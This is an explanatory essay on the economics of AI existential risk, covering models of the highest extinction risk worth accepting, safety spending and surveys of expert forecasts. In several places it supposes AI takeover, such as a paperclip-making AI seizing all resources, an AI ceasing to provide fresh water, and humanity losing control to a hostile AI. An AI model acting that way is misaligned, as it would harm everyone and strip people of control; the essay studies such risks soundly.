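On a chart of GDP per capita, extinction is a line that falls to zero. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) include one in a chart for the whole world in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They draw on ecological economics and argue that an economy devoted to endless growth makes AI more dangerous. They built the chart's five paths to 2050 by calculating the yearly growth rate that each of five studies implied. This method works for modest growth and even for an intelligence explosion, but only a growth rate of minus 100 percent leads to zero. Like the purple line on the Dallas chart, the extinction path shows an outcome without explaining how the economy gets there.

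Output might not fall even if humans go extinct. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes an AI that takes over and uses all energy and materials to make something people don't need, such as paperclips.

Economists who model extinction therefore add a separate quantity, the probability that humanity is still alive. They value the future as

sum over all years of S × D × u(c)

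where S is the probability that humanity survives to that year, D is a discount that gives later years less weight, and u(c) is the utility, or well-being, that people get from consumption c. Extinction sets every later term to zero.

S can fall in several ways. In the paperclip case, it drops to zero as soon as the AI takes over. If the AI pursues human consumption but its goal omits something vital, such as fresh water, S stays at 1 until the AI finds a way to stop providing it. S can also decline slowly as growth creates more dangers. In the last two cases, people might get richer every year until they died, so rising GDP would not be evidence of safety.

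### What is a year of life worth?

Economists need to put a dollar value on life to weigh extra consumption against survival. US agencies use about $10 million per life when they judge safety rules. This figure is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

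In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) spreads the $10 million over the 40 years a 40-year-old might still live, which gives $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

Jones chooses a utility function that fits this number. If risk aversion, γ, is 2, the function is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

where c is 1 for the average American today and death has a utility of zero. Life today is then worth 6 units a year. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, and infinite consumption raises it only to 7. Economists call utility with such a ceiling bounded, and it is bounded whenever γ is above 1.

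### Forty years of AI, or four and a half

In Jones's first model, each year an AI runs raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. People choose in advance how long to run it. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once.

Another year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption but takes away 1 percent of the value of life. Running AI for that year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times a year's consumption (10 ÷ 1). A year of life starts out worth 6 times a year's consumption, and this multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and benefit less from extra money.

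If γ is 1, this value rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before the value reaches 10. That takes 40 years, so people would accept a 33 percent chance of extinction before switching the AI off. If γ is 2, the value reaches 10 when consumption is just 57 percent higher, and people switch the AI off after four and a half years, having taken a 4 percent risk.

If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the limit is 10 ÷ 2 = 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so nobody should switch the AI on, even if γ is 1. Jones says both risk rates are "completely made up".

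The model also assumes that growth stops when the AI is turned off. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024), which summarizes and extends the paper, instead assumes that the economy grows 2 percent a year without AI. In the case where this change matters most, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

### The highest risk worth taking

The second model doesn't need a made-up risk. A planner who cares about everyone decides once whether to use AI. If the planner does, there is a one-time chance that everyone dies immediately. The existential risk cutoff, δ*, is the chance at which both choices are equally good:

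(1 − δ*) × value of the future with AI = value of the future without AI

Suppose AI brings infinite consumption at once and γ is 2. The planner discounts each later year by 2 percent, half for mortality and half for impatience (after allowing for births). At that rate, one unit of utility every year forever is worth 1 / 0.02 = 50. Infinite consumption gives 7 units of utility a year, so that future is worth 7 × 50 = 350.

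Without AI, people start one unit short of the maximum. Their consumption grows by 2 percent a year, so the shortfall shrinks by 2 percent a year, and its total value is 1 / (0.02 + 0.02) = 25. The future without AI is therefore worth 350 − 25 = 325, and

δ* = 1 − 325/350 = 7.1%

Jones's general formula for a singularity that doesn't change mortality is

δ* = 1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × v) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × g / r)

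where v is the value of a year of life, g is growth without AI and r is the discount rate. If γ is 2, this is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1 percent again. If γ is 3, it is 1/13 × 1/3, or 2.6 percent.

Infinite consumption is worth so little because Americans already have six sevenths of the highest possible utility. Only one seventh is left to gain, and ordinary growth would provide half of that anyway.

The table gives Jones's cutoffs, including cases in which AI also halves mortality.

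| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, half the mortality | Singularity, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, growth of 10 percent a year is worth two thirds as much as a singularity. Stanford GSB Insights (2024) quotes Jones as saying such growth would be "just as good", since everyone would become as rich as Bill Gates. That is a slight exaggeration by his own numbers, but the two outcomes are close enough in value that the debate over whether income can become infinite hardly matters for this decision.

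The value of γ matters far more. If γ is 1 or less, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction in return for a singularity, a result Jones finds unappealing. If γ is 1.5, the formula gives a cutoff of 17 percent.

Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1, in line with most estimates of individual behaviour. But those estimates come from people whose consumption changes by modest amounts, and nobody has observed how people value becoming a thousand times richer. The function also uses one number for both people's willingness to shift consumption between years and their willingness to risk extinction. Growiec and Prettner call this "uncharted territory". Both the low and the high cutoffs therefore depend on extending the function far beyond the data.

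### Living twice as long

An AI that could speed up growth fivefold might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it cuts yearly mortality from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. (Constant mortality of 1 percent makes lives in the model longer than real ones.)

Lower mortality reduces the planner's discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, so one unit of utility a year is worth 1 / 0.015 = 67 instead of 50. If γ is 2, the future with a singularity is worth 467, and the cutoff rises to 1 − 325/467, or 30 percent. Longer lives alone would justify a risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent, even if consumption didn't change.

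Jones explains that extinction risk and lower mortality are "in the same units". A person who would otherwise die of cancer cares only about the total risk of dying, whether from cancer or AI. Extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer, but an extra year of life does not.

Some of the 30 percent comes from a larger population. Births stay constant in the model while fewer people die, and the planner counts every additional person as a gain. Jones also gives a simpler example without discounting, in which the same number of people are born every year. There, doubling life expectancy justifies an extinction risk of up to 50 percent.

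Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument further by counting only people who are alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Using it would raise life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe.

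The 97 percent cutoff depends on giving a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, which Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, and with constant death rates, the cutoff falls to about 44 percent. If AI added only 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the cutoff without discounting would be 33 percent.

Under many assumptions, Bostrom finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Waiting can make AI safer, so a risk below the cutoff isn't enough for him to recommend launching. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom still reads Bostrom's paper as a case for acceleration, a position he calls "abhorrent".

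### What about people who aren't born yet?

Extinction also prevents future generations from being born. A planner who cares more about them uses a lower discount rate, and the effect on the cutoff depends on whether AI lengthens lives.

A lower discount rate lowers the cutoff. When Jones reduces the rate from 2 percent to 0.55 percent, the singularity cutoff for γ of 2 drops from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. As the rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff, because the planner would be risking an unlimited future for a limited gain.

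If AI halves mortality, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept rises to about 91 percent. The discount rate is then 0.05 percent with AI and 0.55 percent without it, so one unit of utility a year is worth 2,000 with AI and 182 without it. A 9 percent chance of getting 2,000 is worth about the same as a certain 182.

This result is a reason to doubt how the model sets up the planner's choice. In the model, people who refuse the gamble never find another way to halve mortality. If slower and safer research could do it a century later, a planner who barely discounts the future would lose little by waiting. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay AI while the risk can still be reduced.

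Houlden tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from AI by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause pays off only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by the full tenth. In the other cases, the delay costs more than the added safety is worth. (The post's results for the best length of a pause contained a coding error. After correcting it in August 2025, Houlden found more cases in which some pause is worthwhile.)

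### Does faster growth raise the total risk?

In Jones's models, people who don't use AI face no danger of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) instead assumes that dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist.

Economists distinguish two kinds of risk. State risk comes from having a technology, and lasts as long as people have it without adequate protection. Transition risk comes from developing something new, for example through an experiment that might go wrong.

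With state risk, stagnation can lead to extinction because the danger recurs every year. If the chance of extinction stays at 0.1 percent a year, humanity has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years and is certain to go extinct eventually. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the yearly risk falls towards zero, and faster growth shortens the dangerous period before that happens.

The risk might fall because people spend more on safety as they get richer. At first, they value extra consumption enough to accept new dangers. Later they have more to lose and need extra consumption less, so they give up more of it to stay safe. Yearly risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. In their main model, long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1, which means that the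 value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer. Jones's planner refuses gambles for the same reason.

In their simulation, yearly risk is now 0.1 percent and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving forever. Jumping ahead by ten years' worth of technology raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people skip ten dangerous years.

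Transition risk, by contrast, comes from developing new technologies. If each technology has a fixed chance of causing extinction, developing them twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk doesn't change. Jones's one-time risk is a transition risk. But if developing several technologies at once makes each one more dangerous, faster growth can raise the total risk. Good safety policy makes this less likely in their model, partly because one safety measure can protect against several dangers.

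Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025, December version) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Up to that rate, people can get richer without increasing the total risk of extinction.

This conclusion doesn't apply directly to AI. In the 2024 version, all technologies speed up together, including protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which only the dangerous technology speeds up while safety improves at its old pace, and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. An AI boom could resemble either case, depending on whether AI helps with safety research as much as it helps build more powerful AI. Their more optimistic results also assume good policy, and they say the paper isn't an argument against regulating risky technologies.

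### How much should people pay for safety?

Economists can treat safety as something people buy and ask how much of it they should buy. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting economic activity in response. If AI is at least as dangerous, similar spending could be worthwhile. Jones relies little on the comparison because the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount.

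His other comparison uses the value of life. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5 percent of GDP a year.

This would be the right amount only if the money removed the entire risk. Jones's full model therefore includes how effective the spending is. In the baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction ten years from now. Half of that risk would remain no matter how much people spent. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest, reducing the total risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

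On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The spending adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The table shows how the results change when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
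| Only a fifth of the risk is removable, not half | 5.9% |
| Society also values one future generation, as large as today's population | 29.5% |

Except in the last row, people care only about their own lives. Concern for future generations isn't necessary to justify large spending.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random assumptions, including an extinction risk between zero and 2 percent. Optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs, but zero in a third, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to about an eighth.

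Reaching an answer of zero takes a smaller change to the baseline than the table suggests. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend is about 2.7 percent of GDP if the risk is 0.3 percent, the Covid figure, and nothing if the risk is below about 0.24 percent. A fourfold difference in a risk that nobody can measure could therefore be the only difference between a society that should spend a sixth of its income and one that should spend nothing.

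The effectiveness of spending is even harder to know. Spending 15.8 percent of US GDP would mean trillions of dollars a year, and nobody has tried to reduce AI risk on that scale. Some of the cost could come from slower AI development instead of research budgets, much as the cost of Covid was mostly lost economic activity. According to Gilson (2026), Jones admits that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

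In talks, Jones makes a much smaller practical proposal, saying it is easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of US GDP, or about $100 billion, on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risks of all kinds in 2020, though they think this leaves out a lot of relevant effort. Even if actual spending is many times higher, the case for increasing it doesn't depend on the 15.8 percent figure.

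### Is extinction just eight billion deaths?

Jones's planner sees no difference between an event certain to kill a tenth of the population and a one in ten chance that everyone dies, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both. Many people would consider the second much worse, since in the first case 90 percent survive and can rebuild. Jones accepts that this view could lead to lower cutoffs.

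Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason why people might have an extra fear of extinction. A family or a species can make up for individual deaths by having children, but not for extinction. They argue that this fear, if systematic, would work like a higher discount rate, and they test several rates.

The planner could also include the difference by counting extinction as worse than the deaths alone. If extinction counted as twice as bad, the 7.1 percent cutoff would fall to 3.6 percent. That is a large change, but smaller than the effect of lowering γ from 2 to 1.

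Setting the utility of death to zero causes few problems, because only differences in utility affect the decision, and the value of life determines the gap in utility between an American's life and death. But the function fits poor people badly. If γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is negative, and therefore worse than death, for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less than that and clearly prefer it to being dead.

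The zero also leaves out some bad futures. Humanity might survive AI but permanently lose control of its future, and people might consider some lives under a hostile AI worse than death. A planner who counted those outcomes would accept less risk from AI than Jones's cutoffs suggest.

### Who gets to decide?

*The A.I. Dilemma* assumes a single planner who weighs everyone's interests and can stop AI worldwide. The blog post *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* keeps the assumption that society can decide together but calls it "a big if".

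People would disagree about how much extinction risk to accept. Jones points out that poorer people gain more from growth and so should accept more risk. If γ is 2, the highest risk worth accepting for a singularity is 14 percent for someone who consumes half the US average and 3.6 percent for someone who consumes twice the average. But everyone would face the same risk, so any single decision would expose some people to too much risk and give others too little growth.

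In practice, a few political leaders and company heads may decide for everyone. Growiec and Prettner think these leaders' careers suggest an unusually low fear of existential risk. Jones similarly wonders in his slides whether entrepreneurs are not very risk averse, which would put them near the top row of his table of cutoffs.

AI companies also have an incentive to take too much risk, because a company keeps much of the profit from moving first while everyone else bears almost all of the risk. Competition can make even a cautious company hurry. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model this trade-off between speed and safety in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They find that the risk depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on technology. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

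The planner is still a useful benchmark. If even a planner who receives all the benefits of AI would refuse a 10 percent risk of extinction, a company that takes that risk endangers other people for too little in return. But the model can't predict whether anyone will stop.

### A cutoff is not a forecast

These models don't estimate how likely extinction is. A cutoff of 7.1 percent means only that a planner with certain values should refuse any higher risk. Jones says his results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

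A planner has to compare the cutoff with an outside estimate of extinction risk. When γ is 2 and mortality doesn't change, the cutoffs are 4.9 and 7.1 percent. One of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, 5 percent, falls between them. A small change in that estimate, or in γ, can reverse the decision.

Economists also shouldn't estimate the two extremes separately. Jones argues that the upside and the downside are correlated, because an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to endanger humanity. Suppose such an AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and, if it arrives, a 5 percent chance of causing extinction. The overall chance of extinction is then 1 percent. If new evidence raises the chance of arrival to 40 percent, the chance of extinction doubles to 2 percent, unless the evidence also shows that the AI would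 be safer.

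## What probabilities have been given to the extreme scenarios, and how were they reached?

Planners can't estimate the probability of either extreme by counting past cases, because no AI has ever caused a singularity or wiped out humanity. Researchers can try to infer investors' beliefs from market prices, but mostly they ask people for their estimates. Almost every published probability is therefore an average of personal judgments, and it can change a great deal depending on whom researchers ask, how they word the question and which kind of average they use.

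### What do economists expect if AI advances rapidly?

The most detailed growth forecasts come from the survey Karger and colleagues ran between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the US public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the 4,866 invited experts finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those on the full list, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers.

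Participants gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, it can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere human drivers can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, research that used to take years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but the ability doesn't have to be in wide use.

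On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent probability, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent and the public 18 percent. The economists' median for the rapid scenario was 10 percent, lower than their average because a minority gave much higher answers than the rest.

The table shows the median growth forecasts, both overall and assuming rapid progress. The ranges run from the median answer for the 10th percentile to the median answer for the 90th.

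| | Overall, 2030 | Rapid progress, 2030 | Overall, 2050 | Rapid progress, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.5) | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.2 to 6.5) | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5 to 7.1) |

These figures are average yearly growth in total GDP over 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. The paper's abstract gives an overall forecast of 2.5 percent for every group, but its detailed results give 2.4 percent for the public for 2030.

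The 14 percent is the probability of rapid progress in what machines can do, not of a singularity. The economists expected such progress to produce growth of about 3.5 percent a year, which would double the economy every 20 years but is below the 4.06 percent that US growth averaged from 1951 to 1973. No group's median forecast came anywhere near 30 percent. The survey didn't ask for a probability of extinction either, although some economists commented that existential risk could hold growth back.

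Some forecasts were much higher than the medians. Assuming rapid progress, at least a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10 percent or more by 2050, and about a quarter saw a one in ten chance of growth of roughly 16 percent or more.

### How likely is the technology, and how much growth follows?

A growth forecast has to combine the probability of each scenario with the growth expected in it:

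expected growth = sum over scenarios of probability × growth

The economists' median forecasts for 2030 were growth of 2.0 percent if AI progress is slow, 2.6 percent if it is moderate and 3.3 percent if it is rapid. Weighting these by the average probability of each scenario gives about 2.5 percent (0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3), which matches their overall forecast.

AI experts and economists assign almost the same probabilities to the scenarios. In their summary of the survey, Karger and colleagues report that AI experts gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 62 percent, while economists gave it 61 percent. The groups disagree about how much growth each scenario would bring. The table shows how the 2050 forecast changes when one group's probabilities are combined with the other's growth forecasts. It uses medians, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 100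 percent.

| | Economists' probabilities | AI experts' probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' growth forecasts | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| AI experts' growth forecasts | 3.6% | 3.8% |

Swapping the growth forecasts changes calculated growth by about a full point, compared with 0.1 or 0.2 points for swapping the probabilities. The calculation is rough because it mixes the medians of different questions. It gives 3.8 percent for the AI experts, whose own overall forecast was 3.0 percent.

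Economists also disagree with one another mainly about growth. Karger and colleagues found that about 79 percent of the variance in the economists' 2030 forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario. Disagreement between people about growth in the same scenario contributed 16 percent, and disagreement about which scenario would happen contributed only 0.3 percent. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree about the AI and not about the economics.

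But the 0.3 percent is small partly because economists expect similar growth in every scenario. When rapid progress adds about a percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 10 to 20 percent adds a tenth of a point to expected growth. If rapid progress meant 15 percent growth, the same change would add more than a point. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so two people who gave it the same probability may have imagined quite different levels of AI capability. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it was minor because the written explanations suggest people read the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

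The economists' main reason for expecting so little was that new technology spreads slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Several noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. The survey's web page prominently displayed past growth, and Karger and colleagues concede this may have kept the forecasts close to the trend. Respondents may agree partly because they all saw the same chart, so the survey is weaker evidence for the trend than it appears.

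A different panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20 percent, twice as high as in the main survey, but expected slightly less growth from it in 2030 (3.0 percent instead of 3.3). Opinions about AI may have shifted over the winter, or the panels may have differed. Either way, these economists thought rapid progress was more likely but did not expect much more growth.

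### Has anyone put a number on the singularity?

The closest survey evidence on the red line in the Dallas chart comes from questions about technology. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them assessed the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent thought the argument was about as likely to be right as wrong.

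Other respondents imagined that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median answers gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster two years later, and an 80 percent chance 30 years later. The combined forecast gave even odds that such machines would exist by 2047. Multiplying 50 percent by 20 percent gives about a 10 percent chance that progress will have sped up dramatically by 2049. The chance should be somewhat higher, because the machines could come well before 2047 and leave more time for the acceleration.

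That forecast is about technology, and weak links in the economy could keep the technology from raising incomes. On growth, Karger and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who see roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They reached this number by weighing the arguments for and against, so it is also a judgment. To get an overall probability, readers still have to estimate how likely such AI is to be developed.

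### Five percent, ten percent or fifty?

The best-known estimate of extinction risk comes from the same survey of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the question. Respondents asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median answer of 5 percent. The median was 10 percent when the question was about the same outcome resulting from people being unable to control advanced AI, and 5 percent when the first question was limited to the next 100 years.

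These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from all such causes combined. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The wording also covers futures in which people survive but are disempowered, so even a perfect answer would overstate the chance of extinction, the purple line on the Dallas chart.

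The choice of average matters more than the wording. The mean answer to the first question was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median, because some researchers gave very high numbers. Jones's model gives a cutoff of 7.1 percent for a singularity when γ is 2 and mortality doesn't change. The median is below that cutoff, and the mean is far above it.

Wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey. The combined forecast for when machines would be able to do every task was 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, it was 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but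 the difference between 5 and 10 percent is not a reliable measurement.

People who agree to answer may also differ from those who don't. About 15 percent of the AI researchers responded. Their invitation described the topic only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong views, and Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large bias. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers from a self-selected group, people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. Before the event began, their median answer to a slightly adapted version of the first question was between 40 and 60 percent. They chose from ranges instead of filling in a blank, so selection doesn't explain the entire gap.

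*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts who know least about AI safety research worry least about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read them. The survey can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show that the more worried experts are right.

Language models give much more uniform answers than people. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the first question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10 percent, and 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. This agreement adds little evidence, because the models were trained on much of the same text, which probably includes discussions of the human surveys.

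### What happened when forecasters argued it out?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including superforecasters and specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months neither group had changed the other's views much.

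Longterm Wiki gives the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 as 3 percent among experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* compares both groups' estimates for extinction from all causes by 2100 with Toby Ord's, which is 16 percent. That is about 16 times the superforecasters' estimate and two and a half times the experts'. The blog's author had put the risk from AI alone at 33 percent.

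| Group | Outcome caused by AI | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers | The same, through loss of control | 10% |
| AI researchers | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| Tournament experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |
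| Language models | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 10% |

None of these estimates is for 2050, the year the Dallas chart ends. If the yearly risk were constant, the experts' 3 percent by 2100 would mean about 1.1 percent by 2050, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would mean about 0.14 percent. But if most of the danger comes when AI first becomes powerful enough to take over, and that happens before 2050, most of the risk would fall within the chart's period.

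The tournament's short-term questions offer some evidence about whose forecasts to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's full analysis, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, finds that experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall.

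On AI, however, both groups underestimated progress. Superforecasters had given the advances that happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent, according to Longterm Wiki. This comparison favors the experts because it includes only advances that happened, so someone who gave every possible advance a 90 percent chance would score even better. A fair score would also count advances that forecasters expected but that didn't happen.

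The AI researchers also underestimated progress. In 2023, their combined forecast was that AI would need 27 years to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, about 24 years earlier than forecast.

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated the risk of extinction, but correcting for this would raise their estimates only to a limited extent. Their estimate is the chance that dangerous AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Suppose the superforecasters had given such AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2100. If they became certain it would arrive, their extinction estimate would double from 0.38 to 0.76 percent, still about a quarter of the experts' 3 percent. Most of the gap would then have to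 come from disagreement about what powerful AI would do, much as it does in the growth forecasts of economists and AI experts.

### Three scenarios with no probabilities

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) give no probabilities in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic's institute published in September 2026. They describe scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030 and say that none can be ruled out.

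A scenario starts with three numbers: the share of tasks that AI can do, the share of those tasks people use it for, and how much it raises productivity in them. In the extreme scenario, AI can do half of all tasks and people use it for 60 percent of those, so it affects 30 percent of all tasks. It more than doubles productivity in those tasks. The table adds average growth over 2025–2029, calculated from the paper's GDP figures, for comparison with the forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected.

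| | Tasks done with AI | Productivity gain on them | GDP above its path without AI | Growth in the final year | Average growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 35% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Substantial | 12% | 57% | 8.3% | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Extreme | 30% | 123% | 32.4% | 15.4% | 7.9% |

In the extreme scenario, total factor productivity ends up 13 percent higher than without AI. Machines also become more profitable, so investors build more of them, and the capital stock is 56 percent larger. Together, these raise GDP by about a third, even though many office workers lose their jobs and unemployment reaches 12 percent.

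The 15 percent growth comes mostly from how fast AI spreads. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected only about 1.4 percent of tasks in mid-2026, and in the extreme scenario its reach grows about twentyfold in three and a half years. This growth fades once AI has spread through all cognitive work, unless AI also keeps getting better at that work. Faster research contributes very little by 2030. They say their model can't produce a singularity, so even the extreme scenario is only a burst of fast growth.

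On five-year averages, the modest scenario is close to the economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent, and the substantial one matches what AI experts expected from rapid progress. The extreme scenario is above the range that a typical participant in any group gave for 2030, even with rapid progress. If the survey is reliable, the extreme scenario deserves a low probability, though the quarter of AI experts with the highest forecasts came much closer to it.

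Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new kind of job. They ran the answers through their model to estimate growth, without asking respondents about GDP. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. Half of the results were between 3 and 10 percent.

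When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth, the median forecast was 2.4 percent. The two surveys used different people, at different times, and measured growth over different periods, but much of the gap probably comes from asking about growth directly in one and deriving it with a model in the other. People who expect AI to do most office tasks by 2030 don't necessarily expect the economic boom that a model derives from their answers. The model's results also include only the 3,259 people (about 30 percent of the sample) who answered all five questions, and people unsure about AI may have been more likely to drop out.

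The model leaves out the risk of an AI catastrophe, even in the extreme scenario. Jones, who co-wrote the paper, argues elsewhere that AI's upside and danger are correlated. If so, adding that risk would change the extreme scenario more than the other two.

Leaving out probabilities also makes it easy to mistake a scenario for a forecast. Jack Clark's figure of $44 trillion for the US economy in 2030 is close to the extreme scenario, in which GDP grows by 40 percent from mid-2026. That growth would take GDP from $31 trillion to about $43 trillion. The same calculation gives about $33 trillion in the modest scenario and $35 trillion in the substantial one. Asianet Newsable's headline said Clark saw AI driving GDP toward $44 trillion, but it didn't mention that the paper gives no probability for the extreme scenario.

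### Why are the probabilities so hard to pin down?

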